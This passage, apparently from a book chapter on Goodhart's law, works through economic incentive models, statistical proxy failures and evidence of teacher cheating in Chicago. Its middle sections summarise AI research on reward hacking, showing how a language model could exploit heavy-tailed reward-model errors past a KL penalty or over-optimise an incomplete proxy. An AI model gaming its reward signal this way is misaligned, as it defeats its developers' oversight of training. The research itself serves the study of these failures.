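*b*\* = **f**·**g**/|**g**|² = (|**f**|/|**g**|) cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between **f** and **g**. The ratio |**f**|/|**g**| corrects for scale, since a measure that is very easy to raise needs only a small payment per unit. The cosine reflects alignment. It is 1 when the acts that raise the measure are exactly those that create value, and 0 when a reward for the measure brings no value at all.

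Suppose an employment office pays its clerks by recorded placements. A clerk can find people suitable work or sign them up for one-day jobs that do them no good. If **f** = (1, 0) and **g** = (1, 2), only the first act has value, but the second raises the measure twice as much. Net value is then *b* − 2.5*b*².

| Reward rate *b* | Useful effort | Wasted effort | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Net value |
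|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The best rate is 0.2, which yields a net value of 0.1. If the office could reward useful effort directly, it would pay a rate of 1 and get a net value of 0.5. Distortion therefore reduces the net value by four fifths. In general, the best contract yields cos²*θ* of the ideal net value. The angle in this example is about 63 degrees. At 45 degrees, the office would get half the ideal.

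The clerk wastes two thirds of his effort even at the best rate. The office would still be worse off without the scheme, though all the one-day jobs could make it look like a failure. The scheme is worthless at a rate of 0.4 and does serious harm at 1.

Value rises in every row, so this is an overstated gain rather than a reversal. The loss at high rates comes from the clerk's wasted effort, which the office pays for because he will not take the job unless his total pay makes up for the effort. A reversal requires the second act to do damage. If each one-day job deprived the client of something better, so that **f** = (1, −1), then **f**·**g** would be −1 and any reward would lower value. In this model, the change in value before subtracting the cost of effort is proportional to *b*, so a small reward cannot raise value if a large one would lower it.

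### Adding risk

Luck affects most measures, and an agent who dislikes risk has to be paid to bear it. In the formulas of Holmstrom and Milgrom, this payment is ½*rb*²*σ*², where *σ*² is now the variance of the luck in the measure. Subtracting it from net value changes the best rate to

*b*\* = **f**·**g**/(|**g**|² + *rσ*²)

If *rσ*² is 5 in the employment office, the best rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and net value falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

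Distortion and risk can have the same effect on the best rate. A different office might have a measure that responds only to useful effort, so that **g** = (1, 0), but is noisy enough for *rσ*² to be 4. Its best rate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its net value is 0.1, the same as in the office with the one-day jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly show in a footnote that the cost of manipulating a measure can replace the cost of risk in their model without changing the best incentives. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. A school that found weak incentives worked best could not tell from that alone whether its tests were noisy or its teachers were cheating.

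The theory's argument about risk implies that firms should use less incentive pay where results depend more on luck, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research has failed to show this pattern. One possible reason is that an employer in an unpredictable business often does not know what her staff should be doing, so she has more to gain from paying for results. This failure does not refute the argument about distortion, which holds even for agents who do not mind risk. Evidence on incentives of any kind was thin for a long time. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, complained that economists had made many claims about the importance of incentives for workers but had done little to assess them empirically.

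### Why past correlation misleads

Baker's model shows that a measure can move closely with the goal in past data and still be a poor one to reward. Gibbons illustrates this with a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only the short-run effects of managers' actions, while the share price also reflects the long-run effects, so a manager paid by earnings will neglect the long run.

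The employment office can make the same mistake. Suppose the clerks have always earned a flat wage, so the monthly figures vary only through luck. When local firms are hiring, both recorded placements and their true value go up. Let this shared luck have a variance of 9, and let the measure and the value each have separate luck with a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 9/10 = 0.9, and in past months when the measure was one unit higher than usual, value was on average 0.9 units higher. The head of the office then introduces a reward at a rate of 1, and the measure rises by 5. From past data she would expect value to rise by 4.5, but in the table it rises by 1.

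If all the clerks respond in the same way every month, the correlation after the change is still 0.9. The head of the office could check it every year and find nothing wrong. Goodhart described a relationship that visibly broke down, so the authorities at least had a warning.

The opposite mistake is to reject a good measure because it has been a poor predictor of value. As Gibbons puts it, "alignment is more important than noise". Suppose a measure responds only to useful effort, but the random factors that affect it are unrelated to those that affect value. Under a flat wage, the measure and value would be uncorrelated, yet rewarding the measure would encourage exactly the right work, and the only drawback would be riskier pay.

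### What the model assumes

The formula is only useful to a principal who knows **f** and **g**, and few do. A principal who doesn't know them can estimate the best rate from a trial. She could pay a small reward to some of her staff, find out how much the measure and the value each rise, and divide the rise in value by the rise in the measure. In each row of the table after the first, value divided by the measure is 0.2, which is also the best rate. This holds generally in the model when risk is unimportant. But she would have to assess value independently at least once, and she may be using the measure because that is difficult or expensive.

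If she has to guess the best rate, she should guess low. Half the best rate still gives the office three quarters of the highest possible net value (0.075 instead of 0.1), while double the best rate gives it a net value of zero.

The model also treats **g** as fixed, although people get better at gaming. Suppose the clerks learn over a few years to arrange one-day jobs more efficiently, so that each unit of this effort raises the measure by 4 instead of 2. The best rate falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. If the office keeps the rate at 0.2, net value falls to −0.14. A scheme that passed an honest trial in its first year can therefore do harm a few years later, and the office may need to lower the reward or repeat the trial.

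In this simple version, agents care only about pay and effort, so a clerk on a flat wage does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom more realistically allow that workers may enjoy working up to a point, but they assume that a reward leaves this enjoyment intact. A National Academies Press report calls the economic approach powerful but notes the criticism that it misses important aspects of human psychology. If Manzoni is right that intense incentives can teach people to work only for money, the formula overstates the best rate, because it leaves out the unpaid effort that the reward destroys.

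Pay also has to be a straight-line function of the measure, whereas many real schemes use thresholds. Gibbons points out that an employee who has already passed the threshold for a bonus has no reason to do more that year. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings were higher than the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services in advance. The threshold was partly to blame, because it made the timing of earnings important. Paying the same amount for every extra dollar would have given managers less reason to move earnings between years.

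Employees also consider how their results now will affect them later. A *ratchet effect* occurs when an employer responds to good results by raising the target, which gives people a reason to hold back. *Career concerns* are people's efforts to impress whoever may promote or hire them later. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) added both to a model with a distorted measure and found that stronger ratchet effects, or even more distortion, may raise the optimal monetary incentive. The rule that employers should reward a worse measure less strongly is therefore less reliable in long employment than in a single contract.

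### Changing the job instead of the rate

An employer who cannot improve the measure can still rearrange the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that she should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and those that are hard to measure to another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, with a strong reward for test scores, and another for creative thinking, on a fixed salary. The reward could not then draw the first teacher away from creative thinking, because she would not be teaching it. This helps only if the tasks can be separated, and many teachers would say that basic skills and creative thinking cannot be.

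Employers can also encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage has little financial reason to prefer his work to his private business, so his employer may forbid private business during office hours. A salesman on commission needs fewer such rules because his pay already depends on his sales.

Ownership matters for a similar reason. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest, which were otherwise very similar. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. On their account, a franchisee can have a strong incentive to increase sales because he also gains or loses from the long-term value of the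 business, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentive might let the restaurant run down.

### Bonuses that no court can enforce

A supervisor often knows more about someone's work than the numbers show, even if she could not prove it in court. Lincoln Electric, according to Gibbons, paid piece rates for each worker's output, but about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's opinion of his cooperation, innovation and dependability. Such bonuses can reward what the measure misses, though supervisors' opinions may be biased. Workers also have to trust the firm's promise to pay, because it could refuse and claim that the work was poor. Economists call such a promise a *relational contract*. The firm keeps it only if its future dealings with its staff are worth more than the money it would save by breaking it.

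Suppose a firm owes an employee a bonus of £5,000. If it refuses to pay, nobody will trust its promises again, and it will have to rely on objective measures alone, which will cost it £1,000 a year in lost performance. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing £1,000 a year for ever is equivalent to losing £10,000 today, so the firm pays.

Baker, Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a better objective measure can destroy this arrangement. Suppose a new measure would let the firm manage fairly well without trust, so that breaking its promise would cost it only £400 a year, equivalent to £4,000 today. The firm would then gain by keeping the £5,000. Its staff can see this, so they stop believing in the bonus and stop doing the work it was meant to reward. If objective measures are close enough to perfect, no such promise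 is credible.

A more accurate measure can also have the opposite effect. It may make the whole relationship more profitable, so the firm has more to lose by cheating its staff and can promise larger subjective bonuses than before. An employer who adopts a better measure therefore has to consider both how closely it follows the goal and how it would perform if her staff no longer trusted her.

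## The statistical account: why a proxy can fail without anyone gaming it

In the economists' models, a measure fails because someone responds to a reward, but a measure can also fail when nobody does. If an employer tests 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest score, part of that score will be luck, even if the applicants had never heard of the test. On the statistical account, *selection*, choosing options by their scores, is enough to make a proxy diverge from its goal. *Optimisation*, a systematic search for the option with the highest score, makes them diverge further. Most of the formal work dates from 2018 or later and comes from researchers worried about AI, but much of the mathematics applies equally well to job applicants.

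### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so accepts only options that score above some threshold on a proxy. They use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

The *regressional* kind occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, as with the hired applicant. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

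In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that *x* visits a month to each local employer bring an employment office 10*x* − *x*² jobs, but no clerk has ever made more than two visits. The number of jobs rises in nearly a straight line, from 0 with no visits to 16 with two. The head of the office extends the line to ten visits and expects 80 jobs, but she gets none because so many visits annoy the employers. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

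In the *causal* kind, the regulator's own action breaks the link. Wind speed is a good guide to how much power a site will yield, but if a company builds enough windmills there, the windmills slow the wind. This can happen even if the company understood the wind correctly beforehand. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the scores will probably be less closely correlated afterwards, though the pupils may be no worse off.

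The *adversarial* kind involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive, as in the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on cobras in British India that led people to breed them. At other times people act in advance because they know how the regulator will choose. For example, a clerk who marks an employer's hiring test has no say in who gets the job, but he can add a few marks to his friends' papers to make the employer more likely to hire them.

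Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law to the adversarial kind, but warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The link fits Campbell's missing crime records and the answers taught in Texarkana. Campbell's remedial programmes exploited a regressional effect by admitting the lowest scorers and taking credit when their scores recovered. Kerr's counsellors are close to the cobra effect, since the credit for placements gave them a reason to move clients from job to job. Kerr's soldiers fit none of the four kinds, because their tours of duty involved no proxy.

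Goodhart's case is mainly causal, because the 1971 reforms changed the banking system that had produced the old relationship. But business also moved out of the banks to escape the corset, which was an adversarial effect. If central banks also chose their aggregates because they had fit past data well, and that fit was partly luck, there was a regressional effect too. The categories are therefore better for classifying mechanisms than for classifying historical episodes, which can involve several mechanisms at once.

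### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Let *G* be an applicant's true value to the employer and *E* the error in the test, and suppose that both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the other. The test score is

*M* = *G* + *E*

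The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Its correlation with true value is 1/√2, or 0.71. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a given score, and the winner's true value will be about 2.3.

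An employer who takes the score at face value will be disappointed, because she expects 4.6 and gets half of it. She still does far better than if she hired at random, which would give her an average of 0. With a perfect test she would have hired someone worth 3.24, so the imperfect one gives her 71 per cent of the possible gain. She can avoid the disappointment by halving every score, which doesn't change whom she hires.

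But if she looks only at the people she selected, the test will seem to have stopped working. The correlation between score and value is about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent of scorers and about 0.25 among the top 0.1 per cent. Everyone in these groups has a high score, so the small differences between them mostly reflect luck. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the *benign* form, in which the correlation falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter but the value of those selected keeps rising.

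Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, then for a high threshold *m*

expected goal of those above *m* ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* and *b* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 0, this is half the threshold, as in the example. If the goal varies more than the error, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the fraction is 0.8 when the two are independent, 0.71 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1 when it is −0.5. The result applies when the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. More generally, if goal and error are jointly normal and the proxy correlates positively with the goal before selection, stricter selection on the proxy never lowers the expected value of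 the goal.

### When the errors are extreme

That reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one test record in 10,000 contains a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds hundreds or thousands of points to the score. The mistakes are unrelated to the applicants' ability, and nobody made them on purpose.

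| Applicants | Winning score, normal error | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, with rare gross mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 applicants, there is a 37 per cent chance that no record contains a gross mistake, and the winner is then worth 2.7 on average. Otherwise the job goes to someone whose record has a misplaced decimal point, and who is worth 0 on average. With 100,000 applicants there will almost certainly be several such records, and the employer will do no better on average than if she hired at random. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where further gains in it stop raising the goal or begin to lower it.

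She probably would not have noticed the problem in a trial run. A sample of 1,000 records has a 90 per cent chance of containing no gross mistakes, in which case the correlation would look like the usual 0.71.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting everything that scores above a threshold on the proxy, as the threshold rises. Both assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. The expected goal returns to its ordinary average, as if there had been no selection, when the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual and the goal has a finite average and sufficiently lighter tails. The expected goal instead grows without limit when the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential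 and the goal has a finite average but no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same division when the goal has an upper limit, using a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, stricter selection at first raises the goal and then makes no difference. With a *power-law* error, whose probability density falls only as a power of its size, stricter selection at first raises the goal and then lowers it back to its starting level.

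They explain the drop by noting that a poor candidate needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and that the higher the value a power-law error has passed, the further it tends to exceed it. Suppose the error's density falls as the fifth power of its size and the threshold is 4. Candidates worth 0 who pass score 5.33 on average, while those worth 1 score 5. Among those who pass, the higher scores therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates.

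In this case, even a high correlation may not make strict selection safe. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, an employer whose test has a correlation of 0.9 with true value should be no choosier than the top 49 per cent. To select only the top 1 per cent safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score usually means extreme merit, and the proxy remains excellent.

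In these examples, independent errors may waste the employer's test, but they never make the outcome worse than a random choice. For that to happen, the error must depend on the goal in some way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail at worse levels. Selection then favours the worst outcomes, and the expected goal falls without limit.

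El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them. The proxy estimated users' satisfaction but understated how strongly this attachment develops. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. This is a toy model, as they acknowledge, but it shows that even when a proxy correlates strongly with the goal overall, the version it ranks highest can be far worse than the best one.

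Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case that contradicts the rule that lighter tails are safer. In it, the goal has an average of 1 and cannot go below 0, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is small. As selection becomes stricter, the goal falls towards 0, and it falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*. They call this the *strong* form because the goal goes to its minimum. In their *weak* form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" differently, for any negative correlation among the highest scorers.

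These results also affect a common safeguard in AI. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this by *KL divergence*, which grows as one probability distribution departs from another.

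Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in every 100,000 replies a model gives an answer that scores a million, and that it otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 10. If such high-scoring answers had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the original model, as they would with a power-law tail of exponent 3, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With a normal distribution, such answers would be so improbable that the divergence would be about 5 million.

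Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, whose scores seemed mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for answers with extremely high scores and found only small gains. This is encouraging for those two models, but the theorem linking light tails to good results assumes that error is independent of the goal, which they say seems false in practice.

### Leaving out something of value

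A proxy with no random error can still omit something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world with limited resources for producing the attributes people value, where an AI system optimises a proxy that covers only some of them. This resembles the homeowner's problem with the builder, except that the system has no interests of its own and does exactly what the proxy rewards.

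In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content online. It cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is their sum. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

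Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0, and the total drops to 14.1. The company is now worse off than when it started, although the proxy has risen throughout.

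Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that completely optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy will bring total value down to any given level if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. The usual reason this condition holds is that each attribute has diminishing returns. The second condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough for the chosen level.

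The second condition makes a large difference. If some rule or natural limit kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4 in the example, the system would finish with a total of 19.7, slightly below the best possible 20 and well above the starting point. The theorem therefore gives no reason to abandon an incomplete proxy when the things it omits cannot fall very far.

The theorem also leaves open how soon the harm begins, which matters to a company that could stop in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer either make the system hold the omitted attributes constant or regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that point. In the example, she would have to step in when all four attributes reached 5. Both remedies require her to notice what the proxy omits, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to limit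 a system's effect on a large and unknown set of attributes.

### Proxies that no search can turn against the goal

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system scores well on its training or test signal by means its designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies (rules for how to behave) that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never make the goal worse.

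They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 but rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, it cannot hack this proxy, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot can hack the proxy, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to her.

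A robot that can act at random might clean only the attic, and only half the time, averaging 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal, so the random policy scores higher on the proxy even though it achieves less of the goal. Allowing random policies therefore makes even the proxy that rewards two rooms hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In any environment with a finite number of states and actions, if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or give them all the same score. If only a finite set of policies is allowed, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that scores some policies differently without exactly copying the goal's ranking.

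The first result is less alarming than it looks because the definition is so strict. A dishwashing proxy would count as hackable if a possible policy washed dishes badly but happened to solve climate change, even though no training process would find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability does not guarantee hacking and that the definition is arguably too strict. Under the theorem, a designer cannot rely on a simplified reward to be safe under every possible search, but the theorem does not establish how likely an actual search is to reach the bad policies.

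A looser definition compares the result with what one would have had anyway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes one by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, for proxies that correlate with the goal under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. The paper proves that its own repaired reward function cannot be hacked in this sense. Nor is the employer's test hackable in this sense when its errors are normally distributed, since her top scorer is worth 2.3 and a random applicant is worth 0, though it fails the strict standard because it ranks many worse applicants above better ones.

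### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the minimum information about what she wants that a designer must give a highly capable agent to avoid a catastrophe, if the agent judges its actions only by their outcomes. An untrained robot will probably fall over and do little damage, but a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to suit that objective. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between these two results.

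In simplified form, their result is

bits of information needed ≥ *D*/*p*

where *p* is the best chance, on average, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* depends on the gap between the threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The information needed rises as *p* falls because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify many of them.

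The minimum depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, which makes *D* about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is a manageable amount. If *p* is one in a trillion, she needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, but this is an informal estimate.

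They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who objects to one blackout will object to a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the minimum may remain just as high. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. For now, the result is a warning about fixed objectives under extreme optimisation, and weaker evidence about systems that learn from many related examples.

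Their other result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. If the designer can supply any information, however little, then some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than having no information. This holds when the set of policies is finite and the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. The result resembles the economists' finding that a small reward for a distorted measure can be worth paying when a large one is not. But it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer with a particular proxy still has to find out whether it is suitable and how strongly to optimise it.

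### When people respond to a prediction

"Goodhart's law and machine learning: a structural perspective", a 2023 paper by Goodhart and Hennessy, applies the Lucas critique to prediction rules, which brings strategic behaviour back into the statistical account. In its model, as Majka and El-Mhamdi describe it, a regulator makes predictions from data that people can manipulate to get a more favourable decision.

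A made-up lender illustrates the problem. In her old data, applicants' savings predict how reliably they repay, without any error. She then gives savings a weight *β* in her decisions, and applicants borrow from relatives to make their balances look larger. The heavier the weight, the more they borrow. Some people have richer relatives than others, and this has nothing to do with how reliable they are. If both reliability and access to relatives' money have a variance of 1, and the lender subtracts the average inflation from every balance,

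average squared error = (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

A weight of 1 fits the old data best, but it now gives an error of 1, no better than ignoring savings. A weight of 0.59 cuts the error to 0.29. If the lender keeps fitting her rule to the latest data, she ends up with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. This is slightly worse than she could do, because each time she treats the applicants' current behaviour as fixed. To find the best weight, she has to predict how they will respond to it, as an employer must when setting a bonus.

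### One mechanism or four?

Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza claimed in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 that one principle explains such failures in brains, markets, biological evolution and AI. Braganza summarised the article in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), saying that any use of a proxy creates a pressure that pushes it away from its goal.

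One of his examples is Hanoi under French rule, where the government paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, presumably to breed, and some set up rat farms. Another is the peacock. On one theory, peahens preferred large tails because they signaled a fit male, and tails then grew until the harm to survival outweighed the advantage in mating.

John and his co-authors do not claim that proxies always fail. Braganza says that competition limits the damage in business, because a firm whose internal measures lead it to make unusable products will go bankrupt, but he adds that profit is only a proxy for welfare. He recommends combining several measures, but expects each new one to reveal another omission that requires a further measure, a cycle he calls the "proxy treadmill".

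The journal invited other researchers to publish supporting and critical comments alongside the article. The parallel with evolution offers little practical guidance, because a government can inspect a rat farm or pay for whole rats, whereas nobody sets the peacock's target. Braganza also said the next step was to see whether the mathematical models from the different fields could be unified. Until someone unifies them, the claim of a single mechanism rests mainly on resemblance, and the existing models point to differences that matter in practice.

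Each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure suggests a different response. For a regressional failure, one can discount the scores or reduce the error. For an extremal failure, one can stay within the range where one has data or collect more data outside it. For a causal failure, the regulator needs to know what her own intervention changes, and a more precise version of the same proxy will not help. For an adversarial failure, keeping the formula secret may help, though secrecy does not correct scores that are high by luck.

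Some remedies for one kind of failure make another worse. Adding a dozen small indicators to a score can average out random errors, but it also gives people a dozen more things to manipulate. Halving every score is the right correction for the employer whose scores have normally distributed errors, but a score inflated by a misplaced decimal point will still be the highest after halving.

A shared name helps if it prompts people to ask what their proxy leaves out, and optimising less helps with several of the four. But optimising less is the wrong remedy for the employer with normal errors. If she tests only ten applicants for fear of Goodhart's law, the one she picks will be worth about 1.1, when she could have had one worth 2.3.

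## Does rewarding a measure do more harm than good? Evidence from schools, hospitals and firms

A rewarded measure cannot show by itself whether the reward did any good, so researchers look for an unrewarded measure of the same goal. If paying teachers a bonus for their pupils' scores on one arithmetic test has helped the pupils learn more arithmetic, those pupils should also do better on another arithmetic test that carries no bonus.

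When the second measure rises along with the first, the reward has probably produced a shared gain. When the second rises much less or stays the same, the first measure overstates the gain, and when the second falls, the result may be a reversal. Researchers also need to compare these results with schools or hospitals that had no reward, because both measures might have risen anyway.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites an estimate by Daniel Koretz that a scheme in Kentucky raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had a much smaller effect on a test with no reward attached. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 69th percentile. Anyone who relied on the rewarded test would have greatly overestimated what the scheme achieved.

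A second measure can share the weaknesses of the first. If both are multiple-choice tests, pupils who have learned to guess instead of leaving a blank will do better on both without knowing any more. A second measure can also miss a real improvement, because it covers different material or because the study includes too few schools to distinguish a modest gain from chance.

### Cheating in Chicago

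Cheating is hard to count because people hide it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated how often teachers or administrators cheated in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils gave between 1993 and 2000 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Their sample covered the third to seventh grades and more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

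They looked for two traces of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils do not keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class ranked 0.5 in both years scores 0.5. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.1 the next scores about 1.7.

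The other sign of cheating was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may correct the answers to the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were too similar overall, whether the similarities were concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

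Either trace can appear without cheating. A good teacher may produce a large gain, and a class that has spent weeks on fractions may answer those questions alike. But in most classes the two traces were only weakly related. Large fluctuations in scores were only slightly more common in classes with moderately suspicious answers than elsewhere, but far more common in those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the middle of the range to predict how many of the most suspicious classes would have large fluctuations without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoff they used, they estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes each year on at least one of four tests, and in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent on any particular test.

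The school system then let them check the method. In spring 2002 it retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The retest served as an unrewarded second measure of what the same pupils knew. These are the average gains in reading since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale:

| Classes | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
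|---|---|---|
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested |
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats appeared to have taught their pupils twice as much as the average teacher, but the whole advantage disappeared on the retest. The classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains. The third row is perhaps the most worrying, because those pupils had learned about half as much as usual, and cheating on the ordinary test had hidden that they were the ones who most needed help.

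The study also tracks one indicator as the stakes rose, which is evidence Campbell lacked. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1 per cent. Classes well above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant increase. The threat of reconstitution was enough to encourage cheating, since the city did not reconstitute any elementary school on probation in those years.

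None of this shows that the tests did more harm than good. Suppose that 2 per cent of classes cheat in reading and that cheating adds 16 points to their scores, as it seems to have done in the most suspicious classes. Cheating would then raise the city's average by about 0.3 points, compared with a normal year's gain of 14.3. The cheating that Jacob and Levitt could detect was serious for the pupils concerned but too rare to explain a large citywide rise. Teaching to the test could affect many more classes. Chicago's gain looks overstated because, according to Glewwe and colleagues, a separate study by Jacob found that the city's policies raised scores most for the skills on the high-stakes exam, and that some schools improved their results by moving pupils into special education.

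### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

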